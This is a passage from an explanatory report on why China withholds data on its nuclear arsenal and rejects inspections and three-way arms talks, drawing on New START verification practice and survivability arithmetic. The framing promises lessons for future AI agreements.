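# China's refusal of nuclear arms transparency, data exchange and inspection, and what it implies for AI agreements

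## Arms transparency and China's nuclear forces

Arms transparency means telling other states about one's own weapons. It ranges from publishing a policy to letting foreign inspectors count warheads. Governments use it to reassure rivals, avoid accidents and, where a treaty sets limits, let each party judge whether the others are complying.

China says publicly when it would use nuclear weapons, but it has never published how many it has or where it keeps them. It has also never joined a treaty that would open its nuclear forces to data exchange or inspection, so outsiders have to estimate their size. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) put the arsenal at about 620 warheads and believe it is growing faster than any other. China's record matters for artificial intelligence because, if the United States and China ever agree to limit AI, each will want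 some way to tell whether the other is complying. The two governments have argued about that problem longer over nuclear weapons than over anything else.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a device before 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other members give up nuclear weapons and accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who check that civil nuclear material stays in civil use. The five may keep their weapons for now but must negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The treaty does not require them to declare their arsenals, so China does not violate it by keeping its numbers secret. Kristensen and colleagues point out that most nuclear-armed states have never disclosed the size of their arsenals, though they find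 the other four recognised states more open than China.

### Four levels of openness

China's best-known disclosure about its nuclear forces is its policy of *no first use*. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or under any circumstances. None of the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states has made the same commitment. Such a pledge is a form of *declaratory transparency*, in which a government states its policy and intentions without giving numbers or access. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), published by China's State Council Information Office, calls the country's no-first-use policy and defensive strategy "the most practical measure of transparency".

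Outsiders have little to test a declared policy against. China also promises to keep its forces at the "minimum level required for national security", but it has never defined the minimum. Under this promise, it had roughly 290 warheads in 2019 and has more than twice as many now. Even its no-first-use policy is ambiguous. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Chinese officials have said in private that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks its nuclear forces with conventional ones.

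*Notification* means telling another state about a single event, usually in advance, so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. In September 2024 China fired an intercontinental ballistic missile from Hainan Island into the Pacific. It warned the United States, Russia, France and some others beforehand, but not Japan or the Philippines, which are much closer. The warnings did not disclose how many such missiles China owns.

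Under *data exchange*, a state commits to report the numbers, types and locations of its forces, usually on a schedule. The United States and Russia did this twice a year under New START, their 2010 treaty on strategic weapons (the long-range systems each would use against the other's homeland). The commitment covers the whole force, including parts a government would prefer not to disclose that year.

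*On-site inspection* goes further, because foreign or international inspectors visit a place to check a declaration or investigate a suspicion. China accepts this for part of its civil nuclear industry. In its latest report to the NPT's members, *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists 30 facilities that China has submitted for IAEA safeguards, including power reactors, research reactors and a uranium enrichment plant.

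China's transparency about its nuclear forces is limited to declaring policy and announcing some launches. In both cases, Beijing decides what to disclose and when. A data exchange would require it to report on agreed subjects at agreed times, and inspections would let others check whether the data were true.

### How Washington and Moscow checked each other

*Verification* is the whole process of judging whether a party keeps an agreement. It draws on evidence from several sources, but the Congressional Research Service stresses in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* that the final step is political, because leaders must decide whether ambiguous evidence shows a violation and whether the violation matters.

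The US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties are the most developed example of nuclear arms transparency. At first the two sides relied on *national technical means*, a state's own satellites, radars and other remote intelligence, which it would operate with or without a treaty. From the 1980s their treaties added data exchange, notifications and on-site inspections. New START, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, combined these measures. Twice a year, each side declared how many warheads were on its deployed missiles, in total and at each base. Between declarations, it notified the other side when weapons moved or changed status; the State Department counted 43 types of notification. Inspectors could visit at short notice, up to 18 times a year across all kinds of site. At a missile base, the hosts stated how many reentry vehicles, the casings that carry individual warheads,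 were on each deployed missile there. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its reentry vehicles, so the hosts risked exposure if they gave a false figure for any missile.

The value of declarations and inspections became clearer once they stopped. Russia had blocked inspections since 2022, and in February 2023 it announced it was suspending New START and stopped sending data. The United States could still monitor Russian forces by satellite. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the State Department expressed high confidence that Russia had made no large-scale move above the treaty's limits during 2024. However, it could not determine whether Russia had stayed under 1,550 warheads throughout the year, and thought Russia might have exceeded that limit by a small number at times. Remote intelligence could therefore rule out a large breach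 but not a small one. The department acknowledged that inspections would have reduced this uncertainty without eliminating it.

The expiry of New START on 5 February 2026 left US and Russian strategic forces without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump wants a replacement that includes China, but Beijing has refused three-way disarmament negotiations. Although the three presidents promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" in their November 2026 *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, published by Xinhua, the declaration does not commit them to exchange data or admit inspectors.

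### China's forces since 1964

China decided to build the bomb in 1955, after its leaders felt threatened with nuclear attack during the Korean War and the Taiwan Strait crises. They planned a small arsenal. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026), which draws on Chinese-language sources, quotes Premier Zhou Enlai saying in 1957 that the force "should not be large". Mao Zedong thought about how many bombs were needed in terms of cities, and told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs would be enough to destroy a country like West Germany.

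China first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964. The following year its leaders approved a plan to develop four types of missile in eight years. The shortest-range type was meant to reach US bases in South Korea and Taiwan, and the longest-range type was meant to reach the continental United States. After Chinese and Soviet troops clashed on the border in 1969, the Soviet Union became China's main enemy. By Zhang's account, China's leaders judged their force sufficient in the 1980s, once it could strike back at Soviet cities. They stopped expanding it and making fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that warheads need. The force could do very little damage to the United States, which was by then a quasi-ally.

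China's nuclear arsenal stayed small for decades. Even in 2019, most of its roughly 290 warheads were on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. The present build-up includes some 320 new silos in three desert fields, and the US Defense Department expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Some American officials think China is seeking parity with the United States. Zhang thinks it still wants a reliable ability to strike back, but against a new main adversary with better missile defences and a better chance of destroying Chinese missiles before launch. Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that the expansion will bring parity, since even the highest Pentagon projection, 1,500 warheads by 2035, is less than half the current US stockpile. That comparison does not settle what Beijing intends, and Beijing has done little to clarify its intentions, having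 barely acknowledged that the silo fields exist.

Most of China's nuclear force is on land. Kristensen and colleagues count about 775 launchers for nuclear-capable missiles, 475 of which could hold missiles that reach the continental United States. Many of the 475 are new silos that may still be empty. The other 300 launchers are for the intermediate-range DF-26, which can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, and most of them probably have conventional missions.

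China has six Type 094 submarines with 12 missile tubes each. Their current missile, the JL-3, has a range of roughly 10,000 kilometres, too short to hit the continental United States from the South China Sea. The bomber force is the smallest part of the arsenal. Aircraft dropped at least 12 of the devices that China tested between 1965 and 1979, but the air force's nuclear role then lapsed and revived only around 2017. Perhaps 20 H-6N bombers now carry a nuclear-capable ballistic missile. China showed missiles from all three branches together for the first time at a parade in September 2025. Spectators could see the models but not how many of each China has. The Foreign Ministry cites the parade in the transparency section of its NPT report.

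The Central Military Commission, the top military command, chaired by Xi Jinping, controls China's nuclear forces. The Rocket Force operates the land-based missiles from six numbered bases, and a seventh manages the central warhead stockpile. In peacetime China stores nearly all its warheads separately from the missiles, and only the Commission can order a higher state of alert. One possible exception is submarines on patrol, which some US officials have said privately carry nuclear warheads, though nobody has confirmed this.

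These storage habits complicate any attempt to copy the US–Russian model. New START counted warheads on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed heavy bomber. When the Arms Control Association applied those rules to the China of 2019 in *China's Stance on Nuclear Arms Control and New START*, it counted zero warheads on long-range missiles and 20 for bombers, out of an arsenal of about 290. Even an honest Chinese declaration in the New START format would have left out nearly all the warheads Washington wanted to know about. A treaty covering the whole arsenal would have to include the storage sites, which New START never required of the United States or Russia.

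### Refusal in one place, inspectors in another

China accepts some outside checks in other areas. Besides the IAEA safeguards, it has let international inspectors into chemical plants, and it hosts monitoring stations for the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests. It has also exchanged data with Russia and three Central Asian neighbours on troops and equipment near its northern and western borders. On nuclear weapons, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls on the states with the largest arsenals to cut them in a "verifiable, irreversible and legally binding manner", but in the same paragraph declines to join the United States and Russia in disarmament talks "at this stage".

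China accepts inspectors in some places but will not disclose even the total number of its warheads. It may object to exposing strategic weapons in particular, to inspection by the United States, to rules that others wrote, or to terms that would disadvantage it more than its rival. Each explanation would have different implications for a future agreement, and asking the same four questions about every case helps to tell them apart.

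Transparency measures differ in what they would require China to reveal. A warhead total, the location of a mobile missile and the contents of a chemical plant are all secrets, but they are not equally useful to someone planning a surprise attack. The danger of such an attack is central to China's case for secrecy about its nuclear forces.

It also matters who receives the information. Under New START, each side gave its data directly to its main rival, whereas safeguards data goes to an international agency whose inspectors must report to it rather than to Washington.

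Inspection arrangements also differ in whose rules apply, especially in who chooses what is inspected. Under New START, inspectors at a missile base chose which missile to inspect. China's safeguards arrangement is a *voluntary-offer agreement*, under which a nuclear-weapon state decides which civil facilities the IAEA may inspect. Both count as on-site inspection, but a government that accepts a voluntary-offer agreement has not shown that it would tolerate inspections like New START's.

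The last issue is reciprocity, or what China gets in return. The United States and Russia had forces of similar size, so identical obligations burdened them about equally. China has more than 600 warheads and the other two have over 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Even if all three disclosed the same facts, China's smaller force would have the least to spare if an attacker used them.

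## Why China keeps its nuclear forces secret

### The official doctrine

Chinese officials deny that their government is secretive. In its 2026 NPT report, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the country practises "maximum nuclear transparency without compromising national security". The dispute is over how much information the national security exception excludes.

Beijing holds that each country should decide for itself how much to reveal about its nuclear forces, which rules out any common standard. Nuclear-weapon states differ in the size of their forces, their strategies and the threats they face, so Beijing wants them to disclose more only voluntarily, in small steps and as national conditions allow. China's State Council Information Office reasons the same way about measures to reduce nuclear risks, and concludes in its 2025 white paper that none can apply to every country.

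The white paper also says that "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance". Wu Riqiang, a former missile designer who now teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing, surveyed the scholarly version of this argument in a chapter for Li and Zhao's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016). According to this argument, Washington does not worry about British warheads because it does not fear British intentions, but North Korea's intentions do alarm it. Western scholars answer that missile forces are the safer guide because they cannot change as quickly as intentions can.

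The ministry writes that "inappropriate transparency" may undermine strategic stability, which roughly means that no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first. The ministry does not explain how, but Chinese scholars do, and their explanation is the core of the case for secrecy.

The ministry also objects to designing verification apart from a specific treaty, or drawing up one template for all treaties. It does not reject verification itself. China took part in two United Nations expert groups on the subject and says it has studied the techniques for years. But it holds that a state accepts inspection only together with agreed limits. On this view, other states cannot ask China to open its sites before negotiating those limits. Chinese officials also hold that transparency depends on trust, so the doctrine leaves few ways to begin either inspection or transparency.

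China has defended its nuclear secrecy on similar grounds since at least 1991, when it told the UN Disarmament Commission that transparency must not reduce any state's security and that states should choose the measures through voluntary consultation. In 1993 a Chinese legislator, Peng Qingyuan, added that the countries with the largest arsenals should disclose first. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, compared China's arms control white papers of 1995, 2005 and 2025 and found the nuclear principles almost unchanged, although China blames the United States far more directly in the latest one. Fu Cong, then China's top arms control official, had already done so in 2020, when he said that American "hostile policies" obliged China to keep some ambiguity about its arsenal, as Lo reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

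### How hiding protects a small force

Nuclear weapons deter an attack only if the attacker expects some of them to survive and be used to strike back. Specialists call this *survivability*. A *counterforce strike* threatens survivability because it is meant to destroy a country's nuclear weapons before the country can use them.

*China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, a 2010 study by Fravel and Medeiros of Chinese military texts and leaders' papers, found no sign that Mao or his successor Deng Xiaoping had worked out what their small force would need to survive an attack. When the Second Artillery, as the missile force was then called, began in the 1980s to study how to protect its weapons, it concentrated on decoys and on keeping it unclear how many weapons it had and where they were based. By the mid-to-late 1990s China had about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States.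 These were DF-5s, which stood in fixed silos and needed lengthy fuelling before launch.

A simple calculation shows why ambiguity could work. Suppose China has N missiles, an attacker has located a share f of them, and the attacker destroys each located missile with probability p. Then, on average:

survivors = N × (1 − f × p)

Suppose a country has 20 missiles, and an attacking warhead has a 90% chance of destroying a missile whose location is known. If the attacker has located half the missiles and aims one warhead at each, 11 survive on average. If it has located them all, only 2 survive. Aiming two warheads at each located missile raises the chance of destroying it to 99%, if each warhead succeeds or fails independently. The average number of survivors then falls from 2 to 0.2 when the attacker knows every location, but only from 11 to about 10 when it knows half, because the higher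 chance of destruction doesn't affect the 10 missiles it hasn't found.

The total matters too, because an attacker that has found ten missiles cannot work out f unless it knows N. A strike on those ten might disarm China if it has no others, but would leave ten to fire back if it has 20. Publishing the total would let an enemy work out how many missiles it still had to find, though not where they were. Li Bin, a physicist at Tsinghua and one of the editors of the 2016 volume, calls secrecy about the total "quantitative ambiguity" and secrecy about locations "geographical ambiguity".

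An attacker also has to be more cautious than averages suggest. Even if it knew every location and had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each missile, there would be about an 88 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 survived. China seems to have relied on this kind of doubt. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) modelled Soviet strikes on China's forces in 1984 and American strikes in 2000 and 2010, and found China's ability to retaliate "far from assured" each time. Wu infers that Beijing sets a very low standard for effective deterrence. In an earlier article, Wu argued that adversaries begin to believe a force can retaliate once its missiles can reach them and can move and hide, whether or not the missiles work yet.

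Other nuclear powers can be more open because they protect their forces differently. The United States and Russia rely on large arsenals of similar size, and their treaties required them to exchange even the coordinates of their bases. Britain and France have small arsenals but always keep at least one very quiet submarine at sea, and publishing how many missiles they own does not help anyone find it. In 2016 Wu judged that China could rely on neither form of protection, because its arsenal was small, its land-based missiles were usually off alert and its submarines were too noisy.

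In a chapter for Li and Zhao, Wu wrote that China could not safely reveal the exact number of its weapons, where it stores and deploys them, or the precise range, accuracy, trajectory and guidance of its missiles. But Wu thought China could publish the rough size of its arsenal, the names of missiles in development and news of its flight tests, and that some of this would strengthen deterrence. Wu's version of the survivability argument, the most careful by a Chinese advocate, therefore justifies hiding much less than China hides.

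### Silos that satellites can see

Commercial satellite images show the roughly 320 new silos in China's deserts, so China can no longer hide their locations, though it can still hide which ones hold missiles.

Suppose 100 of the 320 silos hold missiles. An attacker that knew which ones could aim two warheads at each and use 200 in total. Without that knowledge, it would have to target all 320 silos with 640 warheads, about two-fifths of New START's limit on deployed warheads. If it instead fired 200 warheads at 100 silos chosen at random, it would hit about 31 of the loaded ones and, with p at 0.99, leave roughly 69 missiles intact, compared with one if it knew which silos were loaded.

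When China had 20 hidden missiles, publishing the total would have helped an attacker plan. Now that the silos are visible, the total would help much less, because an attacker who learns that 100 of the 320 silos are loaded, but not which ones, still has to hit them all. A list of the loaded silos would let the attacker skip the empty ones, and foreign inspectors could compile that list if they were allowed to open enough silos. Secrecy about which silos are loaded becomes less useful as China fills them. Once every silo holds a missile, the attacker needs 640 warheads, two per silo, with or without that secrecy.

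By this calculation, Beijing could publish a total for its silo missiles with little military disadvantage. It has not done so, which suggests that protecting its missiles from attack is not its only motive for secrecy.

### Competing explanations

Fear of new American weapons is the explanation closest to the official one. According to Fravel and Medeiros, Chinese strategists worry that American satellites and sensors could find China's missiles, accurate conventional weapons could destroy most of them, and missile defences could stop the few that China launches. The United States could then disarm China without using a nuclear weapon. Beijing's main complaint today is Golden Dome, the missile defence programme that Washington launched in January 2025. China's Foreign Ministry says the programme is also meant to defeat missiles before launch.

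The United States has added to the fear by declining to say whether it accepts *mutual vulnerability*, meaning that each side could devastate the other no matter who struck first. Glaser and Fetter (2016) quote Chinese experts who thought that if the United States could not answer so simple a question, "something must be seriously wrong in the relationship". But conventional missiles cannot be the original reason for the secrecy, because China was concealing its nuclear force long before they were accurate enough to threaten it.

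China's distrust of foreign visitors has a more specific history. In the 1980s and 1990s, American scientists toured almost all the facilities where China developed nuclear weapons, as well as its test sites. According to Wu, Beijing knew that intelligence officers were among them but admitted them because relations were good. In 1999 the Cox Report, by a US congressional committee, accused China of stealing American warhead designs. China called the charge groundless, the laboratory exchanges stopped, and Washington failed to revive them. The episode suggests that China's openness depends heavily on its relations with the United States, although the laboratory tours did not reveal where China's missiles were.

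A general dislike of inspectors is a weaker explanation for China's nuclear secrecy. During the negotiations on the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban treaties, China wanted tighter limits on on-site inspection than the United States did. Wu points out that these positions later reversed, with the US Senate attaching restrictions when it approved the chemical treaty and Chinese officials and companies welcoming the inspectors.

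Some of the secrecy looks like habit. Wu traces it to the first decades of the People's Republic, when officials classified everything military because they preferred too much secrecy to a single loophole. China never set up a proper procedure for declassifying information, and no agency gains by releasing it, so old secrets stay secret. The results can be odd. China kept the address of its missile force's headquarters secret even after two American defence secretaries had visited it, yet a provincial environmental office revealed the existence of the DF-41 missile in 2014 by mentioning it in a work report on its website.

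The habit of secrecy extends inside the government. Fravel and Medeiros found that for decades it had kept officials in different agencies from discussing nuclear strategy with one another. Semafor reports that Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks many top officials and experts still know little about that strategy. If so, some of the people Beijing sends to discuss nuclear weapons may not know the numbers that others want from them. Habit explains well why China hides harmless facts, but not why its diplomats have spent 35 years defending secrecy abroad.

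Critics have long suspected that China hides the size of its arsenal because it is growing. Meier and Staack's *Engaging China on Multilateral Arms Control* (2022) reports that China opposed any new transparency commitments at the 2022 NPT review conference. China also defeated calls for a moratorium on producing fissile material, a measure that could have constrained its build-up.

In 2016 Wu called speculation that China had thousands of nuclear weapons irresponsible and baseless, because it had produced only enough fissile material for a few hundred. Wu also urged Beijing to publish a ceiling of 300 or 500 warheads. Beijing never did, and *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (Wu 2025) cites an estimate that the stockpile has since passed 500. If Beijing had published a ceiling, it would have had to stop there or announce that it was breaking it. This is probably the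 best evidence that secrecy protects China's plans to expand its arsenal as well as the missiles it already has.

The wish to hide a buildup only partly explains China's secrecy. Beijing set out its doctrine in 1991, when its arsenal was small and growing slowly, and a government trying to hide all growth would not dig hundreds of silos in open desert or parade new missiles through the capital. Beijing does conceal how far it intends to expand. Wu (2025), in *Keeping Pace with the Times*, describes this as the tradition of a weaker power, which protects its military modernisation and stays highly secretive while it builds up its strength, and only then reassures others. Chinese leaders formed this view partly by watching the superpowers carry out as many nuclear tests as they needed and then propose restrictions on testing for everyone.

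Domestic politics may also matter. Leveringhaus (2025) argues that the Communist Party under Xi has raised the national, social and political value of nuclear weapons to an unprecedented level. Zhao attributes the build-up largely to a belief that China's apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness. These accounts explain the arsenal's growth and the missile parades better than they explain the secrecy. But a government that wants to look strong has a reason to show its newest missiles but withhold a total that would confirm how far it trails the United States.

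### Whether a larger force needs less secrecy

If China kept its nuclear forces secret only to help them survive an attack, it should need less secrecy as its force grows. With N = 400 and p still at 0.9, the same formula gives an average of 40 surviving missiles even if the attacker has located every one. That is twice China's entire long-range force in the 1990s.

Li Bin expected China to become more open as its nuclear forces became more survivable, because it would rely on hiding where its weapons were rather than how many it had. Li also thought that high-resolution commercial satellite images would make some kinds of concealment pointless. By 2010 Fravel and Medeiros could already see part of the shift to more survivable forces, as China replaced missiles that crews had to fuel before launch with solid-fuelled ones on trucks. *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms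 Control?* (Rust, 2025) suggests that a more secure arsenal could make Beijing more willing to discuss measures that reduce nuclear risks, even while it refuses to cut its forces.

Chinese strategists reply that the attacker is improving too. Aiming two warheads at each missile would cut the survivors from 40 to 4, and missile defences would have only those 4 to stop. Wu reports that China's nuclear establishment still worries about whether its forces will survive in future, despite the build-up. In *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, Cunningham and Fravel (2015) described how American capabilities could push China either to enlarge its force or to give up its policy of waiting to retaliate. China has since enlarged its force, but the capabilities it feared have also advanced. Clarke (2025) concludes that Beijing may consider arms control with Washington only once it has at least reached parity,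 which would put any Chinese data exchange a long way off.

More openness might not be reassuring. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, warns that abandoning secrecy could mean China is moving away from a defensive posture. A country has to hide its missiles if it intends to absorb a first strike before retaliating, but not if it plans to launch them before the strike lands.

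### Whether no first use is credible

Beijing asks other governments to accept its no-first-use pledge instead of disclosing the size of its nuclear forces. They object that the pledge cannot be verified because it concerns a future decision. The Soviet Union made the same pledge in 1982 while its military planned for first use, and Fravel and Medeiros note that many American strategists have distrusted such promises ever since.

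The Chinese missile force's training is better evidence of how China would use nuclear weapons than its pledge not to use them first. Fravel and Medeiros read Chinese military texts, including some that circulate only within the armed forces, and found that they are written on the assumption that an enemy has already struck China with nuclear weapons. In a 2006 textbook, the counterattack begins "only after the enemy implements a nuclear strike against us". The two scholars concluded that the pledge does constrain operations. China's practice of storing warheads apart from missiles also supports this conclusion, as does its decision not to deploy the neutron bomb, a low-yield weapon that it had developed by the 1980s and that would have been useful against Soviet tanks.

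The doubts about China's no-first-use pledge mostly concern what counts as first use, especially whether a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces would qualify. Fravel and Medeiros describe a debate inside the Chinese military over whether to drop or qualify the pledge because such an attack was possible. The pledge survived, but some Chinese texts indicate that even a conventional attack that destroyed the Three Gorges Dam could bring a nuclear response. This uncertainty strengthens deterrence, so Beijing has a reason not to resolve it.

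A newer problem is *launch on warning*, in which a country fires its missiles when its sensors detect an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. US intelligence believes China is developing all the components to do this with its silo missiles. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) notes that the white paper mentions "strategic early warning" and "rapid response", which is consistent with that assessment but doesn't confirm it. Cunningham and Fravel class launch on warning as a first-use posture. A Chinese officer could argue that the enemy had fired first, but if the warning were false, China would have started a nuclear war while believing it was keeping its no-first-use pledge.

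China's no-first-use pledge may also mean something different as the country grows stronger. Asia Times argues that a larger arsenal and better missile defences could give China new leverage even if it never abandons the pledge.

China says that its no-first-use policy has never changed and that the other nuclear powers are free to match it. It gave the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states a draft no-first-use treaty in 1994 and renewed the proposal in 2024. Zhao, whom Clarke cites, believes Beijing wants such a commitment mainly because it would amount to the United States accepting mutual vulnerability.

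Li Bin's *Why a Substantive and Verifiable No-First-Use Treaty for Nuclear Weapons Is Possible* points out that some military programmes strengthen a no-first-use commitment while others undermine it. Outsiders could therefore check, for example, whether warheads are in storage or on missiles, and whether a country is acquiring weapons useful only on a battlefield. Satellites cannot detect all of this, so to prove its no-first-use pledge in this way, China would have to open some of the sites that it keeps closed.

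### Secrecy and worst-case planning

Secrecy can also make China's enemies stronger. When Beijing publishes no figures, outsiders make their own estimates, and some have been far too high. In the early 2010s a research team at Georgetown University suggested that China had 3,000 warheads, and a Russian analyst put the number at 1,600 to 1,800, when the better estimates were in the low hundreds. China's arsenal has recently grown, and uncertainty about how large it will become has a similar effect. Wu describes an American debate over whether deterring China and Russia at the same time requires a larger arsenal. Secrecy protects China today, but it may encourage Washington to add warheads, which would make it easier to assign 640 of them to China's silos.

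One of the two main replies from Chinese scholars is that transparency clears up misunderstandings but does not remove real conflicts. In his chapter for Li and Zhao, Wu says the central problem is how the United States will accommodate China's rise, which full disclosure would not resolve. For the same reason, Beijing prefers preventing crises to managing them, and objects when it believes Washington is stirring up confrontation and then asking for safeguards against the consequences.

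The other reply is that Washington would not give China credit for being open. Two scholars whom Wu cites, Xu Hui and Han Xiaofeng, describe American demands for transparency as a trap in which China is bound to refuse and the United States then uses the refusal to discredit and contain it. Another, Guo Rui, found that whether Western media recognised improvements in Chinese transparency depended on how friendly their governments were with China.

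Both replies have some merit, but the Cold War is evidence against the claim that trust has to come first. Washington and Moscow exchanged data and admitted inspectors while each still aimed thousands of warheads at the other, because each feared that the other might attack out of fear of being attacked. Wu now wants China to learn from that experience. The comparison is imperfect because neither superpower risked losing its whole force by revealing where it was. Wu doubts that Chinese strategists will see reducing nuclear risks as a shared interest until they believe their own forces can survive a first strike. Wu therefore asks Washington to accept mutual vulnerability and show restraint in its own weapons programmes. American strategists, however, are discussing how many more warheads to deploy against the new silos.

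## The refusal of three-way arms talks, 2019 to 2026

China has never had to negotiate over inspectors at its missile bases, because it has refused the talks where inspections would come up. Its best-documented refusal began in spring 2019, when the Trump administration started pressing for a treaty to limit Chinese nuclear weapons as well as American and Russian ones.

### The invitation and the empty chairs

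In May 2019, New START had less than two years to run, although Washington and Moscow could extend it by up to five years. Trump had called it a "bad deal". White House officials wanted a successor that would include China and cover "all the weapons, all the warheads, all the missiles", according to CNN's *China 'will not participate' in Trump's proposed three-way nuclear talks* (2019). On 3 May, Trump said he had already spoken to Beijing and that China would very much like to take part. Three days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Geng Shuang said China would not join any negotiation for a three-way nuclear disarmament agreement.

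China refused again in November 2019. After Trump said the United States was discussing nuclear weapons with both China and Russia, Geng replied that the precondition for a three-way treaty did not exist, according to *China says it's not joining a trilateral arms control treaty* (2019), a report by the state broadcaster CGTN. In February 2020 Geng urged Washington to accept Russia's offer to extend New START and then cut its arsenal further. He said China would discuss strategic stability at the Conference on Disarmament, a multilateral negotiating body in Geneva, and among the five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

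In December 2019 Christopher Ford, a US assistant secretary of state, also invited China to begin a bilateral dialogue on strategic security. A Chinese spokesman said in March 2020 that China was "always open" to such exchanges, but *Trump Still Wants Multilateral Arms Control* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reported that Beijing had not yet answered the invitation.

In June 2020 Marshall Billingslea, Trump's arms control envoy, announced on Twitter that he had a time and place for talks with Russia and had invited China too. The Chinese spokeswoman Hua Chunying declined and called American claims of good faith "extremely ridiculous and even surreal", according to DW's *China to skip US-Russian nuclear talks* (2020). When the talks opened in Vienna later that month, the American delegation set out empty chairs with Chinese flags. It also gave the Russians a classified briefing on China's nuclear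 build-up, The Washington Times (2020) reported.

Fu Cong, the head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, answered on 8 July that China would be "happy to participate the next day" if the United States was ready to come down to China's level. He added that he knew this would not happen. The State Department nevertheless welcomed what it called China's commitment to negotiate, and said Billingslea would invite Chinese officials to Vienna. Fu had made no such commitment. His offer was a refusal in practice, because it depended on a condition he expected Washington never to meet. It did specify how far the United States would have to cut, which Beijing usually leaves vague.

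### The American case and Russia's position

The United States argued that a treaty between two countries could not restrain an arms race among three. John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, complained that China could build up without limit while it stayed outside arms control. Trump said in March 2020 that China was seeking to at least double its stockpile over the next decade. Billingslea thought a three-way agreement had the best chance of preventing a three-way race, and accused Beijing of secretly pursuing parity.

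The Americans have turned out to be right that China was expanding its forces rapidly, which Fu denied. *Nuclear weapon modernization continues but the outlook for arms control is bleak* (2020), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), put China's arsenal at 320 warheads in January 2020. SIPRI's figure for January 2026 is 620, so China almost doubled its arsenal in six years rather than ten. These are outside estimates, but no plausible error in them is large enough to explain the growth. There is much less evidence for the charge that China wants parity.

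Billingslea also said that China had an "obligation" to negotiate. The NPT's duty to negotiate in good faith covers China but doesn't require three-way talks, and Beijing could point to other forums in which it was willing to talk.

Russia wanted to extend New START immediately and without conditions. Its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Moscow would not try to persuade China to join, and that the Americans could try themselves if they thought it essential. His deputy, Sergei Ryabkov, said that Beijing would have to agree first and that Britain and France could also join future talks. He reasoned that every remaining warhead matters more as the largest arsenals shrink, so Russia could not go on ignoring other countries' forces.

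Ryabkov's point about Britain and France exposed a weakness in the American case. SIPRI estimated that in 2020 these two American allies had a combined 505 warheads, while China had 320. The United States therefore could not use the size of China's arsenal to justify including China and leaving them out, and had to rely on the arsenal's growth and China's secrecy instead.

### How unequal the arsenals are

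Chinese officials' most consistent objection has been that their country's arsenal is too small to belong in the same negotiation as those of the United States and Russia. Wu Riqiang (2019) made the same argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describing China's force as roughly a tenth the size of the American and Russian ones.

SIPRI's totals show how the gap has changed:

January 2020: 5,800 American warheads ÷ 320 Chinese = 18.1

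January 2026: 5,042 American warheads ÷ 620 Chinese = 8.1

Most of the change comes from China's build-up. If China had stayed at 320 warheads, the United States would still have almost 16 times as many.

The ratio also depends on which warheads one counts. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter in SIPRI's yearbook, includes 1,342 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement in its American total for 2026. Leaving those out gives 3,700 usable American warheads and a ratio of 6 to 1. Counting only deployed warheads gives about 1,770 American against perhaps 34 Chinese, or 52 to 1, because China keeps nearly all of its warheads in storage. A Chinese diplomat can therefore cite the higher ratio and an American diplomat the lower one from the same table.

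The inequality argument was strong in 2020 and is weaker now, though the gap in warheads remains large. Even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many usable warheads as either the United States or Russia, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Apart from Fu's demand for equality, Beijing has not said what ratio would be close enough for talks.

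### What each kind of limit would mean for China

A treaty isn't necessarily unfair to the side with the smaller arsenal. Based on the January 2026 totals, an equal ceiling, a freeze and a proportional cut would have very different effects.

| Arrangement, counting all warheads | China | United States | US–China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 620 and growing | 5,042 | 8.1 to 1 |
| Equal ceiling at China's level | 620 | 620, a cut of 4,422 | 1 to 1 |
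| Equal ceiling of 1,550 | May add 930 | 1,550, a cut of 3,492 | 1 to 1 if China builds up to the ceiling |
| Freeze | 620 | 5,042 | 8.1 to 1 |
| Cut of one-third | 413, a cut of 207 | 3,361, a cut of 1,681 | 8.1 to 1 |

An equal ceiling at New START's level would restrain the United States and Russia, but it would restrain China only if China wanted to build past it. Thomas Countryman, who chaired the board of the Arms Control Association, told a congressional subcommittee in 2019 that applying the treaty's limits to China would mean either giving U.S. approval to a fivefold increase in China's stockpile or cutting American and Russian deployments to China's level. His "fivefold" compared the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads with China's total of about 290. The same limit is now two and a half times China's whole stockpile and about 45 times the number of warheads it may have deployed.

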